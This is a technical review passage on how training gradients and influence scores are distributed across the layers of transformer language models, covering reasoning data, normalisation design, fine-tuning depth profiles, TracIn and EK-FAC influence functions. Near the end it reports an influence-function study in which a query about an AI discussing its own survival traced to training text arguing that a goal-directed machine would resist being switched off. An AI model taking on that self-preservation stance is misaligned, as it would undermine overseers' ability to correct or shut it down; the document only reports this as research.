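The average absolute difference between one layer and the next summarises each profile. The table shows the results for Qwen2-1.5B on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions. The short solutions come from the original dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the detailed ones.

| Attention matrix | Answer only | Short solution | Detailed solution |
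|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.42 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Key | 7.06 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Value | 17.32 | 2.36 | 0.64 |
| Output | 12.91 | 1.97 | 0.64 |

The differences for the value matrices were 27 times smaller with detailed solutions than with bare answers. On ECQA's commonsense questions, they fell from 27.40 to 0.82.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps make gradients more even across layers. Their summary measure alone can't establish this, because making every gradient ten times smaller would also make the differences between layers ten times smaller. But they also report early and late layers separately. For the value matrices on AQuA, the average difference was 37.29 in early layers and 3.94 in late layers when the model saw only answers, a ratio of 9.5. With detailed solutions, the figures were 1.15 and 0.33, a ratio of 3.5. The differences therefore shrank more in early layers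 than in late ones, which uniform scaling can't explain. For the key matrices, however, the differences with only answers were slightly larger in late layers than in early ones.

The researchers suggest that a detailed solution makes each token easier to predict from the tokens just before it. That would explain the smaller gradients, since a better prediction produces a smaller error signal. It explains the change in shape less well, because shrinking one token's error signal at the output reduces its gradient in every layer by the same factor.

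Response length could also account for part of the result. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses have smaller gradient norms when the loss is averaged over tokens. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that the norm fell roughly in proportion to 1/log T for a response of T tokens, probably because a larger share of the tokens in long responses contribute little.

Li and colleagues tested for this with Wikipedia passages of lengths 100, 500 and 1,000, and found that length affected neither the size of the gradients nor their variation between layers. They took this as evidence that the reasoning itself was responsible. However, under the 1/log T trend, the norm would fall by only a third between lengths of 100 and 1,000. If the trend also held for very short responses, going from 2 tokens to 200 would reduce the norm by a factor of 7.6. The Wikipedia test doesn't cover responses as short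 as a bare answer, where length would matter most. Dividing each layer's norm by the total for the example would remove length's effect on overall size, but not any effect on how the norm is distributed across layers.

Making the responses wrong by shuffling the bare answers between questions changed the nuclear norms by less than 1%, as one would expect if the model gave the correct answer about the same probability as a wrong one. Shuffling sentences between detailed solutions raised the norms by an average of 41% to 50% on ECQA, depending on the matrix, and by as much as 81% on AQuA. The largest relative increases were mostly in the first five layers. With Wikipedia text, the gradients for correct and shuffled passages were almost identical, but passages from rarely viewed pages produced much larger gradients than those from popular ones.

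*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren et al., 2025) presents gradients from a four-layer transformer as agreeing with the 2024 study. The gradients' nuclear norms were larger during the first 4,000 training steps than afterwards. But the model learned from reasoning steps throughout, so this compares early with late training, and gradients are commonly smaller late in training with any data.

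### Data quality and the shape of the profile

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, added effective rank and asked whether gradients reflect the quality of training data. They used nine models with 1 to 14 billion weights. For instruction data, they ranked examples by each of four existing quality scores and compared the top 200 with the bottom 200. For reasoning data, they compared difficult mathematics problems from the s1.1 collection with easier ones from GSM8K. The solutions to both sets came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average values for the value matrices of Qwen2.5-7B.

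| Data and quality score | Nuclear norm, high quality | Nuclear norm, low quality | Effective rank, high quality | Effective rank, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, instruction-following difficulty | 2.5 | 10.9 | 110.9 | 13.6 |
| WizardLM, complexity by number of tags | 3.1 | 7.6 | 120.7 | 20.8 |
| WizardLM, difficulty rated by GPT-4o | 3.1 | 6.8 | 114.9 | 19.1 |
| WizardLM, reward model | 2.1 | 7.8 | 113.2 | 36.9 |
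| Magpie, difficulty rated by GPT-4o | 3.0 | 3.1 | 118.0 | 102.7 |
| Reasoning, s1.1 against GSM8K | 1.9 | 2.4 | 170.4 | 126.7 |

On WizardLM, an instruction dataset of mixed quality, the nuclear norm and effective rank both differed widely between the groups, whichever score defined quality. On Magpie, which is cleaner, effective rank still differed but the nuclear norm hardly did. Effective rank differed most in the output matrices on reasoning data, where it was 509.9 for s1.1 and 263.1 for GSM8K. In these tests, the nuclear norm mainly detected responses that fitted the model badly, while effective rank also detected differences among responses that fitted well.

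Li and colleagues interpret a high effective rank as a sign of richer updates. Length is again a competing explanation, because a gradient's effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the example. In the last block's query and output matrices, it can't exceed the number of tokens in the response, since only those positions receive an error signal. The researchers chose the groups by score or source, so the high-quality groups may contain longer responses.

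Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence of a length effect. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't answer, input length had a correlation of 0.36 with the gradient's stable rank, a related measure that compares all the singular values with the largest. Dividing the gradient's stable rank by that of the layer's activations reduced the correlation to 0.18. A similar correction for response length would make the comparison of s1.1 with GSM8K more convincing. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether selecting data by these measures produces a better model.

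The most important result for depth profiles is that, for any one model, the curve of nuclear norm or effective rank against layer kept nearly the same shape whatever the quality of the data. The shape was also similar across model sizes within a family. On GSM8K, for example, the nuclear norm peaked in the middle layers of both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B. Different families had quite different curves, and Llama-3.2-3B had higher norms in its early layers than Qwen2.5-3B.

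A peak in the middle of a Qwen model's profile is weak evidence about any particular example, because very different examples produce the same peak. Comparing two examples at the same layer of the same model is more informative. The 2024 study did find a change in shape, but it compared bare answers with worked solutions, which differ much more than better and worse responses do. The 2025 finding is based on how the plotted curves look, so their shapes could still differ slightly.

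### Gradients pooled over a whole dataset

In *From Parameters to Performance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the nuclear norm to compare the gradients of Qwen-2-0.5B's attention and MLP matrices on two benchmarks. They treated ARC-C, a set of difficult science questions, as a test of reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, as a test of knowledge. In the deeper layers, those nearer the output, the gradient norms stayed relatively high for ARC-C but were much lower for TruthfulQA. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed the same pattern.

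The researchers summed the gradients of all the examples in each dataset before taking the nuclear norm, so the profiles don't describe single examples. If two examples have gradients G and −G in some layer, their sum is zero even if both examples affect the layer strongly. The low values for TruthfulQA could mean that each question has little effect on the deeper layers, or that the gradients from different questions partly cancel there. Taking the norm for each question and then averaging the norms would distinguish these two cases.

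Wang and colleagues conclude from the large gradients that deeper layers matter more for reasoning. In another experiment, they also found large gradients in the deeper MLP layers for archaic or stylistically unusual text, but attributed these to those layers being undertrained. A large gradient is compatible with either explanation, because it shows only that the loss is sensitive to changes in that layer.

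Their pruning experiment provides better evidence about depth. Removing layers 21 to 29 from LLaMA-2-7B clearly lowered its accuracy on ARC-C and two other reasoning tests, but had little effect on a broad knowledge test and slightly improved its TruthfulQA score. The experiment tests which layers the trained model needs when it answers, and these may not be the layers that a new training example would change most.

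## Separating the example's effect from the architecture's

Li and colleagues found that a model's profile keeps nearly the same shape for good and bad data, which suggests that most of the shape comes from the model. The error signal passes down through the same layers whatever the text, and each layer enlarges or shrinks it by an amount that depends largely on the residual connections and on where the network applies normalisation.

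### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A layer's Jacobian, J, is the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the transpose of each Jacobian in turn, so the signal at layer k of n is

δₖ = Jₖ₊₁ᵀ Jₖ₊₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ δₙ

Small effects compound over this product. If each of 35 Jacobians shrinks the signal by 10%, 2.5% of it reaches the bottom layer. If each enlarges it by 10%, the signal arrives 28 times as large. Researchers call these vanishing and exploding gradients. Than (2025) proves in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* that a ReLU network without normalisation has infinitely many weight settings at which its gradients vanish or explode.

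The example affects the Jacobians because its activations determine which ReLU units are on and how much attention each position gets. Two texts can therefore have differently shaped profiles even if their error signals at the output are the same size. But all examples share the weights, so a layer with large weights tends to enlarge every example's signal.

### Residual connections

Because a transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, its Jacobian is I + J, where J now belongs to the branch (the attention or MLP part) and I is the identity matrix, which passes the error signal down unchanged. For two blocks the product is

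(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

and however many blocks there are, the expansion still contains I. One copy of the output's error signal thus reaches every layer intact.

However, the other terms can cancel this copy. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of blocks that alternately add and subtract a fixed fraction of the stream. If the fraction is a half, each pair of blocks multiplies the error signal by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so only 0.6% is left after 36 blocks. The terms can also reinforce the copy and make the signal grow (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Gate Residuals*).

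In trained transformers, the change at each step is usually small. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) measured the error signal in the residual stream on either side of an attention branch and found that its norm usually changed little. But even growth of 2% per block would double the signal over 36 blocks.

### Normalisation before or after each block

The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, a design called Post-LN. GPT-2 and most later language models use Pre-LN, which normalises only the input to the branch, as in the block equations given earlier. If F is the branch, Post-LN instead computes

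z = Norm(x + F(x))

In Post-LN, the error signal passes through a normalisation after every branch, so no copy of it gets through unchanged. Normalisation divides a token's vector by its standard deviation σ, and Than shows that its Jacobian multiplies a vector's length by at most about 1/σ. Each block normalises twice, once after attention and once after the MLP. *SpanNorm* (2026) concludes that if σ is the same throughout and greater than 1, the signal shrinks by a factor of σ² per block. If each addition doubled the variance of the stream, σ would be √2 and the signal would halve at every block, falling to 1/4,096 of its original size after 12 blocks.

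That calculation covers only the skip path, and the branches can restore some of the lost gradient. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) analysed untrained translation models and found vanishing gradients in the Post-LN decoder, which produces the translation, but not in the Post-LN encoder, which processes the original text.

The same paper derives the opposite tendency for Pre-LN. Before training, the branches' derivatives are random and average zero, so each block adds an unrelated piece to the error signal. The signal's variance therefore grows on the way down, and lower layers have larger gradients than higher ones. This pattern is strengthened because σ tends to rise with depth as the residual stream grows, and normalisation divides the branch's Jacobian by σ. The upper blocks then pass the error signal down almost unchanged, and most of its growth happens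 in the lower blocks.

Emadi compared the two designs in transformers with 774 million weights and 36 blocks, training each design three times from different random starting points, for 2,000 updates on 131 million tokens of web text. The table gives the gradient norm of whole blocks late in these short runs, with blocks numbered from 0 at the input to 35 at the output.

| Run | Loss | Lower blocks | Upper blocks |
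|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN, two runs that stopped improving | about 7.67 | at most 0.000007 (blocks 0–33) | 0.04 (block 35) |
| Post-LN, remaining run | 4.98 | 0.023 on average (blocks 0–29) | 0.14–0.20 (final blocks) |
| Pre-LN, same starting seed as the remaining Post-LN run | about 4.51 | 0.15 (block 0) | 0.02–0.06 (all other blocks) |

In the two stalled Post-LN runs, the gradient in the last block was more than 5,000 times as large as in any of the first 34. The Pre-LN profile was much smoother apart from its peak at block 0, which had at least 15% of the blocks' total squared norm, compared with the 2.8% it would have if all blocks had equal shares.

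These norms come from batches of 64 sequences, so gradients from different examples may partly cancel. But averaging 64 unrelated gradients would reduce the norm only about eightfold, and in every block alike. In one of the stalled models, almost all of a single sentence's gradient would probably be in the last two blocks, whatever the sentence was about.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar Pre-LN pattern in longer runs. They trained models with 12, 24 and 36 blocks on about 10 billion tokens and report that gradients were disproportionately large in the shallow layers and weakened progressively with depth. Replacing the residual connection with their gated design made the gradients considerably more even across layers. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer take a learned weighted average of earlier layers' outputs instead of a plain sum. This also spread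 the gradients more evenly in a model with 48 billion weights.

Another recent design, Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of each branch. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes it as a way to limit the stream growth that can make Pre-LN gradients explode. Settings chosen before training also matter. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) studied models that replace normalisation with Derf, an S-shaped function with an adjustable slope. In untrained models with 36 blocks, steeper slopes made the error signal grow more on its way down than it does in Pre-LN.

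### A proof that gradients shrink towards the input

Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LAARA*, argue that gradients are always largest near the output. Their subject is LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it the product BA of two small trainable matrices. The rank of this product limits how complex a change the layer can make, and they want to give higher ranks to layers with larger gradients. Their proof assumes that

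- the slope of the activation function is never more than β, which is at most 1;
- no weight matrix lengthens a vector by more than a factor of γ;
- βγ is at most 1;
- the layers' inputs have about the same norm at every depth.

They write each layer's Jacobian as the weight matrix multiplied by the slopes of the activation function. By the first two assumptions, the error signal can grow by at most a factor of βγ in passing down one layer, and by the third it can't grow at all. Since the layers' inputs are about equal in norm, the weight gradients must shrink towards the input too:

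E‖Gₖ‖² ≤ (βγ)²⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ E‖Gₙ‖²

where E is the average over the data. With βγ = 0.9 and 36 layers, the bottom layer's gradient would be at most 2.5% as large as the top layer's.

In Emadi's Pre-LN profile, block 0 has the largest gradient, at least two and a half times that of any other block, whereas the proof implies it should have the smallest. The proof is wrong because it leaves the skip connection out of the Jacobian. With the identity term included, the limit on growth per layer is 1 + βγ, so the gradient can grow as it moves back toward the input. The proof's assumption about the activation function's slope also fails for GELU, which Emadi's models use, because GELU's slope reaches about 1.13.

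Tripathi and colleagues observed gradients that grew with depth when they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a 12-layer language model. The correlation between layer number and gradient norm was 0.97 for the A matrices and 0.69 for the B matrices. The architecture may contribute to this pattern, because DeBERTa normalises after each residual addition, and the Post-LN run that kept improving in Emadi's experiment also had its largest gradients near the output. LoRA may also contribute. The gradient of A is proportional to B, which starts at zero, so A's gradient can only become large in layers where B has already moved away from zero. The method assigns ranks using measured gradients, so it may work well even though the proof doesn't apply to transformers with skip connections.

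### Representational change in 240 fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning usually changes the activations of a model's later layers most, and a common explanation is that gradients grow towards the output. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested that explanation in 240 runs on 15 models with between 110 million and 6.9 billion weights. Thirteen were transformers, and the other two were Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network.

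The training objectives fell into two groups. Some trained the model to predict tokens, either the next one, individual hidden ones or whole hidden spans. Others trained the model's representation of a sentence. SimCSE, for example, pulls the representations of two noisy versions of the same sentence together and pushes those of different sentences apart. Barlow Twins makes each feature agree between the two versions while keeping different features uncorrelated. Billa calls these two objectives contrastive. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another.

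To measure representational change, Billa ran 290 fixed inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the activations over each input's tokens. This gave two matrices at each of seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the final layer. The Procrustes distance between them is the difference that remains after centring both matrices, scaling them to norm 1 and rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. It is 0 if fine-tuning only rotated the activations, and it can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means change increases towards the output.

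The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, which covered five ordinary ways of training:

- a learning rate that decreases towards the input;
- the same learning rate for every layer;
- LoRA;
- frozen normalisation weights;
- a frozen lower half of the network.

The exception, a Barlow Twins run on the code model CodeGen, had a slope of −0.03. A second similarity measure gave the same sign in every run. In 12 more runs on models with 1.3 to 6.9 billion weights, every slope was positive.

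The decreasing learning rate, which Billa calls the standard condition, favours the later layers, but it doesn't explain the result. For next-token prediction with Pythia-160m, the slope was 0.131 in the standard condition and 0.126 when calculated from the distances reported for a uniform learning rate.

Steepness varied with the objective. In eight of nine models, Billa found that slopes tended to be steeper for objectives whose final-layer gradients were less similar to those from the model's original training objective. How widely the change spread depended more on the model than on the objective. By the second measure, the final layer accounted for 41% of the total change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m and 98% in GPT-2 medium.

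A straight line fits GPT-2 medium's profile poorly. After standard training on next-token prediction, the distance was no more than 0.15 at any of the first six depths but 0.80 at the final layer, so nearly all the slope comes from the final layer. Part of this jump may come from how the distance is measured, because some transformers have a few extremely large activations in their middle layers, which could dominate the matrix norm and hide changes in the other activations.

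Activations changed even in frozen layers. In BERT-base, training on hidden tokens produced a distance of 0.066 at 10% depth. With the lower half of the layers frozen, the distance was still 0.058, presumably because the embeddings below them had changed. Changes can also build up as they pass through the network, which would produce a positive slope even if every layer contributed equally.

### Giving every layer the same relative update

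Billa's main test, the equal-step control, removes differences in how far the layers' weights move at each step. It runs the optimiser AdamW (Adam with weight decay) normally, then rescales each layer's update to a fixed fraction of the layer's weight norm:

ΔW′ = 0.001 × (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

Rescaling each layer's update leaves its direction unchanged. Layer-wise adaptive rate scaling does something similar to stabilise training, whereas Billa uses the rescaling as a diagnostic. If larger updates in later layers were the only cause of the slope, the slope should disappear after rescaling.

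The table shows the slopes for five models, with the standard run before the arrow and the equal-step run after it. In sequential blocks, like those described at the start, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. In parallel blocks, attention and the MLP read the same stream, and the block adds both outputs to it.

| Model | Blocks | Token prediction | Span prediction | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
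|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

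The sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions used SimCSE. In the parallel models, every slope for a contrastive objective became negative. The slopes for token and span prediction fell by about half in CodeGen and almost to zero in Pythia. Billa attributes the contrastive results to very small gradients in the early layers of models that read from left to right. Enlarging the resulting small updates to the required size mostly amplifies noise.

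The difference between block types did not hold in larger models. For next-token prediction, OPT-1.3B's slope fell from 0.219 to 0.099 under the control, while Pythia-1.4B's rose from 0.174 to 0.265. Pythia, the parallel model, had the steeper equal-step slope, the reverse of the result for the small models. Billa concludes that the usual rise towards the output has several causes, whose importance depends on the architecture, objective and scale.

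Pythia-160m's layers changed by different amounts, even though its slope was zero. The distance rose from 0.37 at 10% depth to 0.96 at 40%, then fell to 0.48 at the final layer, and a straight line fitted across the layers is level. The equal-step run also changed the model much more overall than standard training did. After standard training, the distance at 40% depth was only 0.09. Some of the difference between the two slopes could therefore come from how much the model changed, and distances close to the maximum of 1.41 can't differ much from each other.

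The control shows that larger relative updates in later layers aren't necessary for the rise, since the rise persists without them in most of the sequential models. It can't confirm Billa's interpretation that the remaining slope reflects how the model organises information, because changes still build up through the network and equal movements of the weights can have very different effects on the output. Billa suggests a version that equalises these effects, but it would take much more compute.

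Layers that take steps of equal size can also end up at different distances from their starting points, because a layer with consistent gradients can move much further than one whose gradients keep changing direction. For example, 15,625 steps, each 0.1% of a layer's weight norm, make a path nearly 16 times as long as that norm. If all the steps pointed the same way, the layer would finish that far from its starting point. If their directions were random, it would finish only about an eighth of the norm away.

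The comparison of block types uses five models that also differ in training data and tokeniser, with one equal-step run for each objective. Every result measures the effect of a whole training run on hundreds of thousands of sentences, using activations on 290 other inputs. The gradient from one sentence could be largest in a model's first block even if training changes the activations most at the end of the network.

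### Reading one example's profile

To find what is particular to one example, a researcher needs to know what the same model's profile looks like for similar examples. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix the saved weights (a rescaled copy won't do), the definition of a layer and the measure, along with the optimiser's running averages if the measure is an Adam update.
2. Collect control examples, perhaps a hundred, that match the example in length, type of text and loss.
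3. Compute every profile in the same way, and divide each by its total norm to remove any remaining difference in overall size.
4. At each layer, divide the example's value by the median of the controls.
5. Compare the resulting ratios with those obtained by treating each control as if it were the example.

Matching the loss token by token is best, because two sentences with the same average loss could produce different profiles if one contains a single very surprising name and the other has mild surprises throughout.

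The choice of controls determines which effect the comparison isolates. If the example is "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk", controls like "The capital of Sorvane is Pelk" would isolate the effect of the particular names. Sentences about invented rivers and kings would show whether facts about capitals differ from other facts. True sentences about France would be poor controls, because the model already predicts them well.

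Suppose that the comparison gave these values in a Pre-LN model:

| | Block 0 | Block 10 | Block 20 | Block 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velmora sentence | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Median control | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The sentence's profile peaks at block 0, but so do the controls' profiles, as expected from the architecture. The sentence differs from the controls only at block 20, where its gradient is twice the usual size.

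That difference is meaningful only if it is large relative to the variation among the controls. If one control in ten also reaches twice the median at block 20, the difference is weak evidence. Searching all 36 blocks makes a chance result more likely, because an ordinary example would, on average, exceed 95% of controls in about two of them. A fairer test is whether block 20 of the Velmora sentence is more unusual than the most unusual block of nearly every control.

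## Splitting an influence score by layer

If the Velmora sentence has an unusually large gradient at block 20, training on it changes that block's weights more than training on similar sentences would. That change might help the model complete "The capital of Velmora is" without helping it complete "Tarsk is the capital of". To account for this, an influence score combines the training example's gradient with the gradient of the query, the prediction a researcher wants to explain.

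### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the TracIn score in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They begin with an ideal version, in which training uses one example per step and that example gets credit for the step's effect on the query's loss. The credits of all the examples add up to exactly the total fall in the query's loss during training.

Measuring every credit would require knowing the query before training began. For a small step, however, the fall in the query's loss is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up this estimate over a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

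TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ g(z; θₖ) · g(q; θₖ)

Here z is the training example, q is the query, and θₖ and ηₖ are the weights and learning rate at checkpoint k. Examples with positive scores, called proponents, reduce the query's loss, and those with negative scores, called opponents, increase it. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

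A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so at each checkpoint it splits by layer without any approximation:

g(z) · g(q) = g₁(z) · g₁(q) + g₂(z) · g₂(q) + … + gₙ(z) · gₙ(q)

The terms can have opposite signs. Suppose a network has three layers with two weights each, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Layer | Training gradient | Query gradient | Dot product | Estimated fall in query loss |
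|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (2, −2) | (−1, 2) | −6 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.1 |

The training example's total influence on the query is small because layer 1's positive contribution and layer 3's negative one mostly cancel. If layer 3 were frozen during the step, the estimated benefit would be seven times as large. Layer 2 contributes nothing because its gradients for the training example and the query, though both sizeable, are perpendicular. Percentages would be confusing here, since layer 1 accounts for 700% of the total and layer 3 for −600%.

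Self-influence is an example's influence score on itself. Each layer's term is the squared norm of its gradient, so the terms never have mixed signs, and the TracIn profile is the squared-norm profile from the earlier sections, summed over checkpoints. Garima and colleagues used self-influence to find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 image dataset and ranked the training images by score, and the top fifth contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. They computed the scores from the last layer only, whereas Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, favour the middle attention layers for language models.

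Rescaling affects TracIn more than it affects gradient norms, because it can change the sign of the score. If the network in the table uses ReLU and has no bias terms, multiplying layer 1's weights by 1.1 and dividing layer 3's by 1.1 leaves every output unchanged. But the dot products for these layers become about 5.8 and −7.3, and the total falls from 1 to about −1.5. Both scores are correct, since a small step of plain gradient descent on the training example would lower the query's loss in the original network and raise it in the rescaled one.

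### Influence functions and the curvature matrix

TracIn estimates what the training steps did. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how the final weights would differ if the training data contained an extra copy of the example. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training has found the weights that minimise it. Now add the loss on z, multiplied by a small number ε, and let θ(ε) be the new minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

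∇J(θ(ε)) + ε g(z; θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ/dε) + g(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the rate at which the query's loss falls as ε grows:

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

An extra copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N. Without H⁻¹, the formula would be TracIn's dot product at a single checkpoint.

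The inverse matrix accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose z has equal gradients along two directions, but the average loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first. A small move along the first would make predictions on other examples much worse, so the new minimum lies only a hundredth as far along it as along the second. The inverse also removes the effect of rescaling. If a layer's weights become 1.1 times as large, both of its gradients shrink by a factor of 1.1 and its curvature by a factor of 1.21, so the score stays the same.

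The derivation assumes a single minimum and a model that has reached it, and large networks rarely meet either condition. Their Hessians may have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so the inverse may not exist or may give meaningless results. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates H by linearizing the network's outputs in its weights and never has negative curvature. The constant λ, called damping, limits the effect of nearly flat directions. With λ = 0.1, the inverse multiplies the gradient by about 10 rather than 10,000 in a direction with curvature 0.0001.

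Damping also changes what the score estimates, from the result of retraining from scratch to the result of continuing training from the final weights on z alone, with one penalty for changing predictions on the other training data and another for moving the weights. Such a score can't capture the effect of a training example that caused the network to reorganise itself early in training.

### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

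The curvature matrix for GPT-2 small would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which avoids forming the full matrix. The sizes below are for the first MLP matrix in a block, ignoring biases.

1. Set the curvature between different weight matrices to zero. This leaves one block of curvature per matrix, but the block still has 5.6 trillion entries.
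2. Approximate the block by two smaller matrices. Each token's gradient is the outer product of an input and an error signal, so the curvature is an average of products of the two. EK-FAC averages the inputs' products and the error signals' products separately, as if inputs and error signals were independent. The two resulting matrices have about 10 million entries.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, which are the directions along which the inputs and the error signals vary independently. Pairing one of each gives a direction for the weights, and there are 2.36 million pairs.
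4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions. This corrects some of the error from step 2.
5. Add λ to each measured value, and divide the query's gradient along that direction by the result. The dot product of this adjusted gradient with a training gradient is the influence score.

The error signals for steps 2 to 4 come from next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Step 4 uses gradients summed over all tokens in a sequence, so it partly accounts for the interactions between tokens described earlier.

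Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against a direct simulation of the damped problem, using small networks and a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and both were more accurate than the plain dot product of gradients. In the language model, the sequences with the highest dot products had no noticeable connection to the query.

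### The cost of treating layers as independent

Step 1 makes a depth profile possible. If curvature links no two layers, each layer's block has its own inverse, and the score becomes

influence(z, q) ≈ Σₗ gₗ(q)ᵀ (Gₗ + λₗI)⁻¹ gₗ(z)

with one term for each layer l. A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows what the approximation leaves out. Let the curvature be 2 for each weight and 1 between them, and let the training gradient be (1, 0) and the query gradient (1, 1). Treating the layers as independent gives a score of 0.5, all of it in layer 1. The full calculation gives 0.33. Extra weight on the example lowers weight 1, and weight 2 rises to protect the predictions on other data, which makes the query worse.

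The full score can also be split in two ways. Multiplying each weight's movement by the query's gradient shows where the weights move, and gives 0.67 for layer 1 and −0.33 for layer 2. Adjusting the query's gradient for curvature and then multiplying it by the training gradient shows where the example's own gradient acts, and gives 0.33 for layer 1 and 0 for layer 2. The two splits match only when the layers don't interact.

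Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each approximation matters. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, then retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data to see how well influence scores predicted the results. For networks with 16 units per layer, the table shows how much of the total drop in prediction quality from the exact Hessian to K-FAC came from ignoring links between layers. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the correction in step 4.

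| Hidden layers | Passes through the data | Share of curvature error | Share of lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 100 | 9% | 25% |
| 8 | 10 | 7% | 13% |
| 8 | 100 | 13% | 26% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8% | 47% |

Ignoring the links between layers caused little of the error in the curvature but up to about half (47%) of the lost accuracy. That 47% is a share of a smaller loss, though, because all the methods gave similar results after long training. Depth isn't the only factor, since the share was between 25% and 47% in wider networks with one hidden layer.

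Links between layers may matter less in language models. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that these links become relatively weak as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model has tens of thousands. But the proof covers only untrained networks with at most one hidden layer.

The profiles in Grosse and colleagues' study also cover only the MLP blocks. These contain 46% of the weights in GPT-2 small and a higher share in larger models, where the embeddings take up less of the total. A low value at some layer therefore doesn't rule out a strong influence through that layer's attention weights.

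### Layer profiles in models of up to 52 billion weights

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, all small by present standards. For their main comparison of layers, they took 50 queries and the 500 most influential training sequences for each, out of at least 10 million candidates. They divided the largest model's layers into nine groups and looked at how influence was distributed across the groups for each of the 25,000 query-sequence pairs. On average, it was spread nearly evenly from the bottom layers to the top.

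The curvature term may partly explain this. As the previous section showed, the architecture can give some blocks larger gradients for every text. But if all of a block's gradients are ten times as large, its curvature is a hundred times as large, and its contribution to the score doesn't change. This holds even with damping, because Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping term λ to a tenth of that layer's average curvature.

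Profiles for particular kinds of query were less even:

| Type of query | Where influence was concentrated |
|---|---|
| Famous quotes, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina* | Upper layers |
| Simple facts | Upper layers |
| Arithmetic, programming and translation | Middle layers |
| Role-play as an AI system | Mainly middle layers, with some in lower and upper layers |

The smallest model showed similar but less consistent patterns.

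The researchers then re-ranked 10,000 influential sequences using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the query "Inflation is often measured using", with the answer "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequence contained the name of the index when they used the lower or upper third. When they used the middle third, it was a passage about trade, consumer confidence and house prices that never mentioned the index. For a query in which an AI system discusses its own survival, the upper third gave a text on business management with the phrase "survive and thrive", while the middle third gave a passage arguing that a machine with a goal would resist being switched off.

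These examples support the view that middle layers carry more abstract similarities, but the profiles have two weaknesses as evidence about learning. All 500 sequences for a query share the same query gradient, so if that gradient is concentrated in the upper layers, most of the 500 profiles will be too, even if the sequences affected the whole network. The selection also favours sequences whose layer terms have the same sign, because a sequence like the one in the first table would have too low a total to qualify.

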